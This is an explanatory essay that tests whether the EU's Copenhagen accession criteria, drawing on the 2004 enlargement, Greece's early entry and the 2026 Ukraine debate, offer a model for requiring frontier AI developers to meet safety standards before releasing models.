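# The Copenhagen criteria as a model for AI: should developers have to meet safety standards before release?

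## The Copenhagen criteria and the argument from them to AI

The Copenhagen criteria are the conditions that a country must meet to join the European Union (EU). The leaders of the member states, meeting as the European Council, set them at a summit in Copenhagen in June 1993. Communism had collapsed in Central and Eastern Europe, and the twelve member states had to decide whether to offer membership to a whole region, though they had never admitted more than three countries at once. The leaders promised that those countries could join once they met the conditions.

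Some people want the small number of companies that train the most capable AI models to have to meet an established body of safety standards before releasing them, much as countries must meet the Copenhagen criteria before joining the European Union. The EU has several decades of experience, some of it bad, with applying this kind of rule to countries that want to join.

### What a new member gets and what it takes on

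A country that joins the EU gets a vote, a place in the common budget and access to the single market, in which goods, services, capital and people move freely between member states. The budget moves money between members, and each new member has to settle the terms on which it takes part. In October 2026 the Council of the EU, made up of member states' ministers, approved conclusions on the financial package for Montenegro's accession, according to The New Union Post's *Montenegro edges closer to EU accession, 3 chapters at once* (2026).

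The vote matters most to existing members, because some decisions need unanimity. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, warned in *Europe and the challenge of enlargement* (1992) that every accession would make consensus harder. Existing members also cannot offer partial membership, so a country is legally an outsider until it joins. Mazur (2024), in *On the Verge of the Next EU Enlargement*, notes that the EU has no associate or observer tier and that old and new members have the same legal rights and obligations.

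In return the newcomer takes on the *acquis communautaire*, or acquis, the whole body of EU law in force. It comprises the treaties, the legislation made under them, the EU court's rulings, and declarations and international agreements. Marktler (2006), in *The Power of the Copenhagen Criteria*, put its length at about 80,000 pages. It has kept growing, and Panchulidze and Youngs (2024), in *Beyond the Copenhagen Criteria*, point out that this raises the cost of compliance for candidate governments. Mazur observes that an applicant must accept the rules before it gets any chance to shape them.

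### What the leaders wrote in 1993

The European Council (1993) spent only two sentences on the conditions themselves. They contain three criteria:

- The political criterion is stable institutions that guarantee democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities.
- The economic criterion is a functioning market economy that can cope with competition inside the Union.
- The legal criterion is the "ability to take on the obligations of membership", and the leaders counted among those obligations a commitment to the Union's political, economic and monetary goals.

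The leaders also named the Union's capacity to absorb new members as an important consideration. It never formally became a criterion, but it means that a country can meet all the criteria and still have to wait to join.

Summaries, including Marktler's, often shorten the legal criterion to "adoption of the acquis", and the European Parliament's fact sheet *The Enlargement of the Union* includes the adoption of EU rules in its wording of the criterion. This is a fair description of what candidates face today, but it misreads the 1993 text, which refers to an ability to take on obligations. A country could in principle show that ability before it had passed the laws in question. The leaders did stress the "approximation of laws", meaning that candidates should bring their laws closer to the EU's, but they did so in a separate passage on cooperation, and they began with rules on competition.

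Over the next few years, the EU came to demand that candidates adopt and apply its law before joining. At Madrid in December 1995, the leaders called for more intensive preparation of the candidates, including "the adjustment of their administrative structures" (European Council, *Presidency Conclusions*, 1995). This shifted attention from passing laws to the offices and courts that would have to apply them, though it still did not require candidates to adopt the acquis before entry. Marktler attributes the shift to the candidates' record, since most were managing to adopt EU laws but lagged well behind in implementing and enforcing them. Mazur dates the strategy of getting EU norms adopted before admission to after Copenhagen, with the leaders endorsing it at Luxembourg in 1997.

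The strict version of "conformity first" came out of administrative practice, after the EU had already promised membership. When talks opened with six countries on 31 March 1998, the British foreign secretary, speaking for the Council presidency, laid down full acceptance of the acquis (the body of EU law) as a principle of the negotiations, as a minister later told Parliament (Hansard, 2000). According to Mazur, by 1999 the Commission's tests for closing a topic included full acceptance of the law, satisfactory progress in preparing for accession and no request for extra time.

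Some of the criteria are also easier to check than others. Marktler found that the Commission's progress reports contained two or three pages on democracy and rights, compared with a dozen on the economy and the acquis. The political pages repeated the same formulas from year to year. They recorded weak courts, widespread corruption and serious discrimination against Roma, yet the Commission still found that the countries met the political criterion. Its assessments were much more exact on the acquis, where it had detailed provisions to compare against. Without similarly detailed standards, an AI developer's "safety" would be hard to assess in the same way as a country's democracy.

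### From application to ratification

Under Article 49 of the Treaty on European Union, any European state may apply for membership if it respects the Union's values, which include democracy and the rule of law, and commits itself to promoting them. The Council turned Morocco down in 1987 because it is not a European state. Article 49 also makes the European Council's conditions of eligibility part of the assessment, which gives the criteria agreed at the 1993 summit a basis in the treaty.

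The country applies to the Council, which asks the Commission for an opinion. The Commission sends the country a long questionnaire and compares its laws, and how it implements them, with the entire acquis. If the opinion is favourable, the member states may grant candidate status and later open negotiations, each by unanimous decision.

The negotiations that follow are mostly about when and how the candidate will apply the acquis, because its content is not negotiable. The EU divides this body of law into chapters such as taxation, fisheries or public procurement. The round that ended with ten accessions in 2004 had 31 chapters, and there are now 35. The European Commission's factsheet *EU accession negotiations* (2025) groups 33 of them into six clusters and leaves out the last two, on institutions and "other issues".

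Each chapter begins with screening, in which the Commission compares national law with EU law and lists the gaps. The EU may then set opening benchmarks, which the candidate must meet before talks on a cluster begin. Once the candidate has met the closing benchmarks, the member states can provisionally close the chapter, again by unanimity. Under rules from 2020, the EU can reopen a closed chapter if the candidate backslides. The cluster called "fundamentals", which includes the judiciary and basic rights, opens first and closes last.

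Montenegro opened accession negotiations in June 2012 and had provisionally closed seven chapters by November 2025. A year later, after the talks on taxation and regional policy ended, it had closed 25 of 33, according to The Brussels Times' *Montenegro nears EU accession goal as two more negotiation chapters closed* (2026). It is hard to tell from these figures how much of the acceleration reflects faster reform in Montenegro and how much reflects members' greater willingness to enlarge the EU. Mazur describes accession as predominantly a political process, despite its technical procedures.

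Once the members have closed every chapter, the parties draft an accession treaty. It may contain transitional arrangements, which delay a particular rule or right for a fixed time after entry, and safeguard clauses, which let the EU restrict a new member's rights if it fails to meet its obligations. The European Parliament must consent to the treaty and the Council must approve it unanimously. Then the candidate and every member state must ratify it, by a vote in parliament or a referendum, so a single member state's failure to ratify stops the accession.

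### Developers, release and standards

The AI counterpart of the candidate country is the frontier developer, or frontier lab, a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, lists twelve companies that have published a frontier safety policy, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list is only a rough guide to who is at the frontier, because a company can publish a policy without being there and the list includes no Chinese developers.

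In the analogy, release corresponds to accession. A developer releases a model when it makes the model available outside the company, either as a service or by publishing its weights, the trained parameters that determine what the model does. Anyone can copy and run a model with published weights, called an open-weight model, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Internal use is anything the company does with the model before releasing it, including testing, even if the model is never released.

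The comparison is imperfect because a country outside the EU has none of the powers of a member, whereas a developer can use all of a model's abilities before releasing it, and bears whatever risk comes with running it. A pre-release requirement, which is a rule that a model or its developer must satisfy before the model can lawfully be released, does not cover internal use unless lawmakers extend it.

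A country also joins only once, while a developer releases one model after another, so it is unclear whether the applicant should be the company or the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Accession is closer to their view, because the Commission examines a country's institutions and administration as well as its rules. Checking each model separately would be more like approving a new drug.

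Standards are written requirements against which someone can check a company or a product. An organisation that sets standards is a different thing, and it may exist for years before it has produced any that are fit for use. The EU blurs the difference for its candidates, because the same institutions and member states that make the acquis also judge who meets it. AI regulation tends to split the work. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains that the EU's AI Act outlines the safety requirements companies must meet before sale, while industry-led organisations write the detailed standards, which were still incomplete in 2024. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government body that tests frontier models, but its existence does not by itself give the country an acquis for AI.

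### Five conditions

Others have already proposed that AI developers should need permission. OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful frontier models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a proposal posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, closely resembles the accession model: it includes a defined safety standard, an independent audit before deployment, a regulator that can block a release, and incident reports afterwards. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the literature on treaties between states and recommends a conditional treaty of its own. The comparison with EU enlargement does not seem to have an established advocate, though, so it is safer to test the argument than to defend it.

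The argument is that conformity before entry makes sense when five conditions hold. The cases from enlargement and from AI regulation test them.

1. Leverage is greatest before entry. Until accession the member states can withhold the market, the money and the vote together, and a candidate that wants them has a reason to reform. Afterwards the newcomer has a vote of its own. The heaviest sanction left is to suspend a member's voting rights, and Mazur notes that the EU had never used it. Panchulidze and Youngs add that the criteria failed to guarantee democratic standards after accession. Carried over to AI, the claim is that a government has its firmest hold on a developer while the developer still needs permission to sell.

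2. Harm from a non-conforming entrant spreads and is hard to undo. If a bad entrant hurt only itself, or if the others could throw it out the next morning, it would be simpler to admit everyone and deal with failures as they came. The Commission argued in 1992 that a country without a competitive market economy and adequate administration "would disrupt the working of the Community". In a market without internal frontiers, one member's lax food inspection is a problem for all of them. The worry persists: CEP's *Towards a New Generation of Safeguard Clauses* (2026) cites Enrico Letta's 2024 report on the single market, which called for carefully designed safeguards and transition periods to limit such effects. The parallel in AI is a model whose dangerous abilities come to light only after release, when many people use it or already hold copies.

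3. A settled body of rules exists. A candidate can read the acquis before it applies, and when it disagrees with the Commission both can turn to the same text. Settled does not mean frozen, since the acquis changes every year. But without written rules of some stability, "conformity" comes down to an official's impression of the applicant. In AI the methods for evaluating models are advancing faster than the formal standards, according to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*.

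4. Someone can check conformity and refuse entry. In enlargement the Commission does most of the checking and the member states do the refusing. Both are necessary. An inspector whose findings bind nobody can only write reports, and a government that can block an entrant but cannot look inside it has to guess. An AI regime would need testers with real access to developers and their models, and an authority whose refusal a developer could not simply evade by releasing elsewhere.

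5. The entrant can bear the cost. Candidates rewrite their laws and rebuild their administrations years before they see the full benefits, and the EU pays part of the bill. In 1993 the leaders pledged continued budget support, in particular through PHARE, the aid programme for Central and Eastern Europe. A frontier developer might find the price of an audit small beside the price of training a model. A start-up or a university group that wants to publish an open-weight model might not, and a regulator would have to decide whether to exempt such entrants, help them pay or keep them out.

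## The 2004 enlargement: adopting EU law before joining

On 1 May 2004 ten countries joined the EU, the largest group ever to join at once. Eight of them had lived under communist governments until about 1990: the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia. The other two were Cyprus and Malta. All ten had to adopt the acquis before joining, which makes this round the best available test of whether countries that conform before entry continue to do so afterwards.

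### Adopting the acquis

The eight post-communist candidates had to fit the acquis, about 80,000 pages of EU law, into legal systems designed for planned economies. Sedelmeier (2016) points out in *Compliance after Conditionality* that they also had to build from scratch the administration that would apply it.

The candidates from Central and Eastern Europe had a guide to the EU's single-market legislation, the part of EU law that governs trade. EU leaders asked for it at Essen in December 1994, and the European Commission published it as *Preparation of the Associated Countries of Central and Eastern Europe for Integration* (1995). Six of the ten countries that joined in 2004 opened negotiations in March 1998, and the other four in February 2000. Sedelmeier writes that the Commission's yearly reports on the candidates led them to compete over their rank.

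By November 2001 Cyprus had closed 23 of the 31 chapters, more than any other candidate, and Romania, which did not join until 2007, had closed 8. A British minister told Parliament that the candidates had together provisionally closed 74 chapters since January (Hansard, 2001). Slovakia started its talks almost two years after the Czech Republic and finished them on the same day, 13 December 2002. Slovakia may have caught up, but a shared finishing date for ten such different countries also suggests that the member states had decided to admit them as a group.

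The EU made that decision before the candidates had finished the work. In October 2002, the European Commission's *Towards the enlarged Union* (2002) recommended closing the talks. The Commission judged that the ten already met the political criterion and, as a later opinion reproduced by EU Monitor puts it, "will have fulfilled" the economic and legal ones by the start of 2004. The parties signed the accession treaty in April 2003. The European Commission (2003) then published a *Comprehensive Monitoring Report* on the ten as a last check before entry. So even in the strictest round up to that time, the EU applied "conformity first" by accepting a forecast of conformity and continuing to inspect while the candidates completed the rest.

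### Why the EU wanted conformity first

The single market was the main reason for requiring countries to adopt EU law before joining. Goods cross its internal borders without customs checks, so unsafe machines or toys from a country that enforces product rules badly can reach shops in every other member state. A country that ignores pollution rules also lets its factories undercut competitors that obey them. In the 1995 guide, the European Commission described the Union's own interest as making sure the single market worked properly after enlargement, for the benefit of all members.

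In its scoreboard for December 2025, the European Commission still warns that every member state suffers economically if just one fails to transpose a directive, an EU act that countries must write into national law. Of the 1,022 single-market directives due for transposition by then, 51 were still missing from the law of at least one member state.

This reason works well for the parts of the acquis on product safety and animal disease, where a lapse in one country can reach others through trade. It gives weaker support for requiring a candidate to improve its town sewage works before joining. In AI, the same reasoning would support pre-release standards for dangers to people who never chose to use a model, such as cyberattacks carried out with its help. It would give less support to standards for how useful the model's answers are.

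New members' voting rights gave the EU another reason to require them to adopt its laws before joining. A country that joined with its old laws in place could vote on rules it had not yet adopted, and could block changes wherever the EU decides by unanimity. It could also protect an ally, because the EU can suspend a member's rights for a serious breach of its values only if all the other members agree that the breach has occurred.

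Once a country has joined, the EU can no longer threaten to exclude it, and the sanctions it can use instead are slower and milder. The European Commission can open an infringement procedure, which may end with the EU's court imposing a fine. In 2025 it opened 552 procedures and referred 71 cases to the court, asking for fines in 20 of them (Eunews, 2026). The Commission says single-market cases last 44.5 months on average. When the court rules against a country, compliance takes another 64 months on average.

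### The external incentives model

In *Governance by Conditionality* (2004), the political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier built a theory on this difference in leverage. They compared cases from many policy areas and candidate countries and concluded that an "external incentives model" best explained when candidates adopted EU rules. The model treats accession as a bargain. Under conditionality, the EU gives a reward, such as membership, only if the candidate meets stated conditions. The candidate's government accepts the bargain if the reward is worth more to it than what it would lose by meeting the conditions.

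Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, break the bargain down into these parts:

- **Size and speed of the reward.** Membership brings money and votes, so it moves governments more than a trade agreement does. A reward that is many years away moves them less.
- **Clarity of the conditions.** A government that does not know exactly what the EU wants may delay, do too little or pass the wrong reforms.
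- **Credibility of the promise and the threat.** The candidate must believe that the EU will admit it if it complies and will keep it out if it does not. Disagreement among the member states weakens both beliefs.
- **Domestic cost.** Reforms can cost a government votes or coalition partners, and they can hurt groups with the power to block them. The state may also lack the staff or money to carry them out. Buscaneanu and Li (2024), in *The External Incentives Model Embedded*, who re-evaluated the model for five of the EU's eastern neighbours, separate the cost of transforming a country from the cost of regulation.

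Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier describe their model in words, but it can be written as an inequality. Let V be the value of membership to the government, discounted for the wait, and C the domestic cost of the reforms. Let p be the probability that the EU admits the country if it meets the conditions, and q the probability that the EU admits it even if it does not. A strong promise of membership means a high p, and a strong threat to withhold it means a low q. Clarity, d, is the probability that a government that tries to comply does what the EU wants.

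A government that does nothing has a probability q of getting in. If it tries, it gets in with probability p when it has read the conditions correctly and q when it has not. Trying therefore raises its chance of entry by d × (p − q), and the government complies if

d × (p − q) × V > C

Suppose, using invented numbers, that membership is worth 100 units to a government and is five years away. Discounted at 5% a year, V is about 78. The conditions are clear (d = 0.9), and both the promise (p = 0.9) and the threat (q = 0.1) are strong. The left side is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 78, or about 56. If the reforms cost 30, the government carries them out.

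Now suppose that membership is twenty years away and the government sees only an even chance that the EU will keep its word. V falls to about 38 and the left side to about 14, so the same reforms are no longer worthwhile for the government. Something like this seems to have happened in Turkey and Macedonia (now North Macedonia). Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier found that both countries made early democratic progress, then regressed once it became clear that the EU would not reward it soon. In surveys between 2005 and 2010, 55 to 59% of EU respondents opposed Turkish membership.

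The threat also weakens before entry, because the EU invests in a candidate as the talks advance and finds it harder to turn back. Suppose a candidate is one year from joining, p is 1 and q has risen to 0.7. V is now about 95, but the left side is only about 26, so a reform costing 30 that the government had put off until then would not be worth doing. The ten countries signed their treaty a year before they joined, so the EU's leverage over them was probably already weakening during the final checks of 2003. An AI regulator would face the same problem if it let a developer announce a launch date, and customers plan around it, before the tests were complete.

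After entry the country already has V, so only the penalties can still change its behaviour. Suppose 25 of the 30 units were one-off costs and applying the rules costs 5 units from then on. If the country expects a 30% chance of a penalty worth 10, breaking the rules costs it 3 on average. Since that is less than 5, the model predicts that the country will stop applying the rules.

### What happened after entry

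Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier themselves expected compliance to get worse in every field after accession, though less so in the single market, where the Commission and the court can act without the member states' unanimous consent. They checked this using reasoned opinions, the formal warnings the Commission sends when a first letter to a government has not settled a suspected breach.

The prediction failed for the acquis. Most new members received fewer reasoned opinions per year on average than most old ones in 2008–2015, with Poland the main exception. The model was more accurate on democracy, where Hungary and Poland went backwards after joining and the EU could not stop them. *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* (2019), the journal version of the paper, concludes that the model still accounts for most of the variation between countries and fields, and that credible incentives are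 the crucial condition for success. It also acknowledges that the model's conditions are too abstract to test well without more detail about the setting.

Other counts show the same result for the early years. Sedelmeier (2008) reported in *After conditionality* that almost all the new members complied with EU law better than almost all the old ones in the first four years after the enlargement. In his later count of reasoned opinions and court referrals for 2005–2010, even Poland and the Czech Republic, the weakest of the ten, did better than the average old member.

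Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017), in *Larger and more law abiding?*, studied compliance with EU law after every enlargement since 1973. They compared new members with the median old member in the same year, because the number of EU laws a country could break grew more than tenfold between 1978 and 2010. Lithuania, Latvia and Slovakia were among the most law-abiding countries in the EU. Poland fell behind on compliance, possibly because large states, whose votes matter more to other members, can worry less about their reputation.

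More recent figures are less favourable to the ten countries, but as a group they still do not lag behind. On 1 December 2025 they had an average of 21 open single-market cases each, calculated from the European Commission's totals, compared with 27 for the fourteen remaining members that joined before 2004. Hungary had 41 cases and Poland 38, the third and fourth highest totals in the EU, while Latvia had the fewest, with 8. Hungary also had the largest share of wrongly transposed directives. Poland, despite its many cases, is one of only three members that comply with court rulings within the Commission's target of 18 months. These totals leave out cases of late transposition and count open cases instead of warnings, so they cannot show whether the newcomers' lead has shrunk since 2015.

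Sedelmeier reports that neither sunk costs nor the accession treaty's temporary special safeguard clause can explain why the new members kept complying after they joined. The sunk-cost explanation is that they had already paid most of the cost of compliance before joining. In the example above, if applying the rules cost only 2 units a year instead of 5, an expected penalty of 3 would be enough to keep them complying.

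Börzel and Sedelmeier credit conditionality itself. Their main evidence is a contrast with Greece, Spain and Portugal, which joined in the 1980s without comparable demands. Like the eastern entrants, those countries had weak administrations and were poorer than existing members, but theirs is the only round in which new members complied worse than existing ones. A statistical test gave more qualified support. It compared all new members over their first ten years, controlling for power, public support for the EU, and either wealth or administrative quality. Conditionality had a clear effect when the researchers used the absolute number of infringements, a weaker one in a second version of the test, and no significant effect in a third. They call the evidence preliminary and admit that the test cannot separate conditionality from other features unique to the eastern round.

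Sedelmeier proposes two ways the effect could have lasted. To pass so much law so fast, the candidates set up specialised offices near the centre of government that tracked each EU obligation and checked the quality of the new laws. These offices could work well even where the rest of the civil service did not. Governments also learned from the yearly reports to see compliance as the mark of a good member. He found that specialised capacity and a pro-European government went together with good compliance among the new members, but not among the old ones.

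If the EU offices are the reason, much of the benefit of a pre-release requirement for AI might come from the staff developers hire and the procedures they set up to pass. That benefit could be lost if developers later cut these back, as some of the new members did with their EU offices after joining.

### Real application or compliance on paper

A country can write a directive into national law and then fail to apply it, and this may not show up in the infringement figures. The Commission learns about bad application largely from complaints by citizens, businesses and campaign groups. Where such groups are weak, few people may complain. An AI regulator that depended on outsiders to report what happens inside a developer would have the same problem.

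Falkner, Treib and Holzleitner argued in 2008 that the new members belonged to a "world of dead letters", in which governments adopt EU law quickly and correctly but do not apply it in practice. Börzel notes in *Why Noncompliance* (2021) that the evidence comes mainly from social policy directives, especially those on equal treatment of men and women at work. Inspectors in the post-communist countries were particularly weak in this field. But old members also often fail to apply these directives, so the field is a poor guide to the rest of EU law.

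Studies of other fields mostly found no problem specific to the eastern members. Toshkov examined electronic communications, consumer protection and animal welfare in detail, and concluded that the new members' failures to apply the law were no larger than those elsewhere and no different in kind. Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama studied how countries applied 24 directives on the internal market, the environment, social policy, and justice and home affairs, and found that a gap between law and practice was no more common in the new members than in the old, except in social policy.

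These studies have weaknesses too, since they draw on evaluation reports, many by consultancies working for the Commission, and cover a limited number of fields. Börzel thinks it is too early to dismiss paper compliance entirely but doubts that it accounts for the newcomers' good record. This seems right, because infringement cases cover bad application as well as missing laws, and if paper compliance were as widespread as the sceptics say, researchers should have found it in more than one of the fields they examined.

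### Exemptions in both directions

Some candidates could not adopt all EU law before joining, so negotiators agreed transitional arrangements in specific fields, according to CVCE (2004), an archive of European integration history. Poland, for example, had until the end of 2015 to fully meet the EU standard for urban waste water treatment. It could also restrict farmland purchases by citizens of other member states for twelve years. The EU mostly granted delays where a rule required expensive construction or affected a sensitive national interest.

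Börzel and Sedelmeier found little support for the idea that the newcomers broke so few rules because generous exemptions delayed when the rules applied to them. The new members held only slightly more exemptions than most old ones, and the eastern enlargement added a smaller share of exemptions to EU law than the enlargements of 1973 and 1995 had. Many of the exemptions also worked against the newcomers, because the old members had insisted on them to limit their own costs from enlargement.

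The best-known of these concerned workers. The old members feared a wave of migration from the much poorer east, so the treaty allowed them to restrict access to their labour markets for up to seven years. The limits applied to workers from the eight post-communist countries and spared those from Cyprus and Malta. Each old member chose its own policy:

| Old member | Policy towards workers from the eight countries |
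|---|---|
| Sweden, Ireland | No restrictions |
| United Kingdom | Open labour market, with compulsory registration and limits on welfare |
| Finland | For two years, a work permit only if no Finn was available for the job |
| France | Restrictions for five years, depending on sector and region |
| Germany, Austria | Work permits for the full seven years, until 1 May 2011, and limits on some services |

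Poland and Hungary responded by limiting workers from countries that restricted theirs. Border checks on people also remained at first, because the new members only later joined the Schengen area, whose states have abolished such checks between them.

The new members thus took on most of the obligations of membership at once but waited years for one of its main benefits. The EU could have kept some of the leverage it lost on 1 May 2004 by tying this benefit to compliance, but the restrictions depended instead on the calendar and on each old member's worries about its own labour market. A new member that applied EU law perfectly gained access to German jobs no sooner than one that did not. A government admitting an AI model in stages, first to a small group of users and then to everyone, could avoid this fault by making each stage depend on how the model performed in the previous one.

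## Greece in 1981 and Ukraine in 2026: joining first, conforming later

Greece joined the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, on 1 January 1981, six and a half years after the fall of a military dictatorship. The European Commission had advised a period of preparation first, but the member states overruled it. In 2026 the Commission considered letting Ukraine join early, and the member states refused.

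### Greece's early entry

An association agreement that took effect in 1962 offered Greece the prospect of joining the Community. The Community froze most of that agreement after army officers seized power in Greece in 1967. Civilian rule returned in 1974 under Konstantinos Karamanlis, whose government applied for membership in June 1975. The Copenhagen criteria did not exist yet, but the Community already expected its members to be democracies. Marktler points out that Spain's accession under Franco was unthinkable. In a 1978 court case, the Commission argued that only a European state whose constitution guaranteed pluralist democracy and human rights could join.

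In its opinion of January 1976, the Commission supported Greek membership in principle but proposed a preparatory period with Community aid before full membership, because it thought the Greek economy needed large structural changes. It also worried about drawing the Community into Greece's disputes with Turkey. Karamanlis protested, and within two weeks the Council had set the advice aside and backed negotiations for full membership. The ministers acted mainly for political reasons. They wanted to support a new democracy and feared that a delay would look like a vote of no confidence in it.

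The accession treaty gave Greece a full vote and a commissioner from the first day. Greece had five years to phase in most of the economic rules, such as those on remaining tariffs and farm prices. The transition lasted seven years for the free movement of Greek workers and for peaches and tomatoes, which competed with crops from other member states. Outside these fields Greece had to apply Community law at once, although nobody had checked beforehand whether the Greek state could apply it.

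In several fields the Greek state could not or did not meet its obligations on time. The treaty required Greece to introduce value added tax by January 1984, but the Council postponed the deadline twice, and Greece introduced the tax in 1987. On Crete, the authorities let a rubbish dump operate in a ravine at Kouroupitos in breach of waste rules that had bound Greece since it joined. The Community's court ruled against Greece in 1992. When little changed, it imposed a penalty of €20,000 a day in 2000, the first time it had fined any member state.

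Greece also used its vote to improve its terms. The socialist party PASOK, which had campaigned against membership, won the election of October 1981, and five months later its government asked the Community for more money and for special treatment under the rules. Unlike a candidate country, Greece could block the accession of new members, and in December 1984 its prime minister, Andreas Papandreou, threatened to block Spain and Portugal unless the Community paid more to its Mediterranean regions. The other leaders agreed to a new funding programme the following March, with about 2 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) for Greece.

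This record fits Börzel and Sedelmeier's finding that the southern entrants of the 1980s complied worse than existing members. It does not prove that early entry was to blame, because Greece's administration would have been weak even if it had joined later. The other two southern entrants, Spain and Portugal, applied in 1977 and waited nearly nine years, but the Community did not require them to adopt its law while they waited. A long wait apparently does little for compliance unless the candidate has to prepare during it.

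Early entry may have done more for Greek democracy. PASOK took power peacefully in 1981 and kept Greece in the Community, and the country has remained a democracy since. Spain's democracy, though, survived an attempted military coup in February 1981, before Spain joined, so the prospect of membership may be enough to steady a new democracy.

The EU later required the eastern candidates to go through a preparatory period much like the one the Council had refused to impose on Greece. The Greek experience was probably one reason for the change. The EU also changed its approach because by the 1990s it had many more applicants and, with the single market, far more law for them to adopt.

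### The plan for Ukraine

Ukraine applied for membership four days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and became a candidate that June. By early 2026 it had completed the screening of its laws, but the EU had not opened any negotiating clusters. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, was blocking the talks over the treatment of the Hungarian minority in western Ukraine. At the end of January President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said Ukraine would be ready to join by 2027. He presented membership as an economic security guarantee in a possible peace deal with Russia, according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU says no shortcut to Ukraine reforms amid 2027 membership speculation* (2026).

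On 10 February Politico reported that EU officials were discussing a plan to meet that date, informally called "reverse enlargement". It had interviewed ten unnamed officials and diplomats, and it described five steps. The EU would first prepare Ukraine as far as possible, giving it informal guidance on the clusters while Hungary blocked their formal opening. The officials ruled out simplifying EU law at this stage, according to the Polish research institute IES (2026). The EU would then create a form of membership that Ukraine could take up before meeting all the criteria, with rights and obligations added gradually. The remaining steps dealt with Hungary's veto. Officials hoped the Hungarian election in April would end it and were preparing alternatives in case Orbán won, according to European Pravda's *Politico learns details of "accession in advance" proposal for Ukraine* (2026).

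Supporters expected early membership to give Ukraine new momentum for reform and to prevent disillusionment with the EU. They also had a security argument, which Bond (2026), of the think tank Centre for European Reform, sets out in *Ukraine's EU accession process*. He calls Ukraine the keystone of Europe's defence against Russia and warns that it could end up in limbo like Turkey, a candidate with little prospect of joining. Russia could then exploit Ukrainian resentment, and an unstable, heavily armed country on the EU's border would endanger its neighbours. Insisting on a fixed front line before entry would let Russia delay accession by continuing to fight. Even so, Bond does not think Ukraine can be ready for full membership by 2030.

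Critics objected that the plan would create second-class members. *EU Enlargement* (2026), from the Berlin research institute SWP, calls reduced voting rights for a new member discriminatory and notes that no newcomer has ever had to accept them. Zelenskyy had already said he did not want membership with partial rights. Because the EU has no partial membership, a lasting version of the plan would probably need a treaty change or improvised arrangements outside the EU's formal institutions, according to CAP Reform's *Enabling Ukrainian EU membership* (2026).

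German officials worried about losing leverage, fearing that countries admitted before meeting all the criteria might never meet the rest. Ukraine's recent record gave them some grounds for concern. In the summer of 2025, Zelenskyy moved to end the independence of Ukraine's anti-corruption agencies and backed down only after an outcry from civil society. An EU official complained to Bond that the Ukrainian parliament had passed no legislation that mattered to the EU between November 2025 and April 2026.

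The plan would also have been hard to explain to the other candidates. After more than a decade of talks, Montenegro had opened all 33 chapters, while Ukraine had opened none. If Ukraine had entered first, governments in the Western Balkans could reasonably have concluded that strategic importance mattered more than reform. In terms of the external incentives model, the EU's threat to exclude countries that do not comply would have become less credible to all of them.

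The objections about status and leverage are hard to meet together. If the EU gave Ukraine full rights on entry, it would lose most of its leverage, as it did with Greece. If it held back votes, farm subsidies and market access until each reform was complete, it would keep much of that leverage, but Ukraine would be the second-class member that SWP describes. Reverse enlargement leaned towards holding rights back, which makes it less risky than the Greek precedent suggests, but Ukraine's president had turned down that version of membership.

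### What the member states decided

The Commission never formally proposed the plan. The member states' ambassadors dismissed it at an informal dinner with Commission officials in early March. *Ukraine's integration into the EU is already advancing* (Anghel, 2026) dates the dinner to 5 March and attributes the rejection partly to the description "membership first, reforms later", which appeared to challenge the principle that candidates earn their place. Marta Kos, the commissioner for enlargement, had already told a conference in Tallinn on 13 February that "full membership comes only after full reforms". But she welcomed the debate about new models and wanted candidates that delivered reforms to gain faster access to EU policies.

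The informal preparation went ahead without early membership. By mid-March, Ukraine and Moldova, whose applications the EU handles together, had received technical guidance on all six clusters, according to The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova open all accession chapters* (2026).

Orbán lost the April election to Péter Magyar, whose government reached an agreement with Kyiv on the Hungarian minority. On 15 June the EU opened the first cluster, on the rule of law and democratic institutions. Magyar continued to block other clusters for a while, but by 13 October negotiations covered 24 of the 33 chapters, according to The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage* (2026).

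On 20 November, diplomats expected Hungary to lift its objections to the last two negotiating clusters, according to Euronews' *Hungary to drop veto on opening full EU talks with Ukraine* (2026). The EU then approved the screening of Ukrainian law in both, which allowed the process to move to the next stage, according to KP.UA's *Угорщина розблокувала два останні переговорні кластери для вступу України до ЄС*.

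Ukraine now aims to finish the talks by the end of 2028. The Commission told it to speed up its reforms to meet that goal, according to Xinhua's *EU sets out accession roadmaps, urges Ukraine to accelerate reforms* (2026). The member states would then have to ratify a treaty, so even on its own timetable Ukraine would join well after 2027.

Some differences in rights may return through that treaty. The Brussels Times' *EU sets framework for expansion, hints at tougher safeguards for new members* (2026) reports that in October the Commission proposed to "significantly limit" financial support for Ukrainian agriculture and market access for sensitive farm products. It also proposed stronger safeguards for use after entry. Poland and the other countries that joined in 2004 also accepted limits on some benefits of membership, but they kept their full votes.

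### Gradual integration

The EU has settled on a middle course called gradual integration, in which a candidate gains access to particular programmes and markets as it meets the rules for each. According to SWP, the European Council adopted the policy in 2023 without saying how it should work in practice. CAP Reform explains that gradual integration leaves EU law as it is, whereas reverse enlargement would admit the country at once and require the EU to write exemptions and temporary limits for it.

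Germany and France proposed something in between in the spring of 2026. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, suggested an "associate membership" with a commissioner and members of the European Parliament who could not vote. Zelenskyy called it unfair. The main options differ in what a country gets before it conforms:

| Option | Status before full conformity | Votes | Markets and money |
|---|---|---|---|
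| Greek accession, 1981 | Full member | Full from the first day | Most at once, some after five or seven years |
| Reverse enlargement | Member with partial rights | Limited at first | Added as reforms are completed |
| Associate membership | Associate with seats in EU institutions | None | Market access in stages, main budget funds only after full membership |
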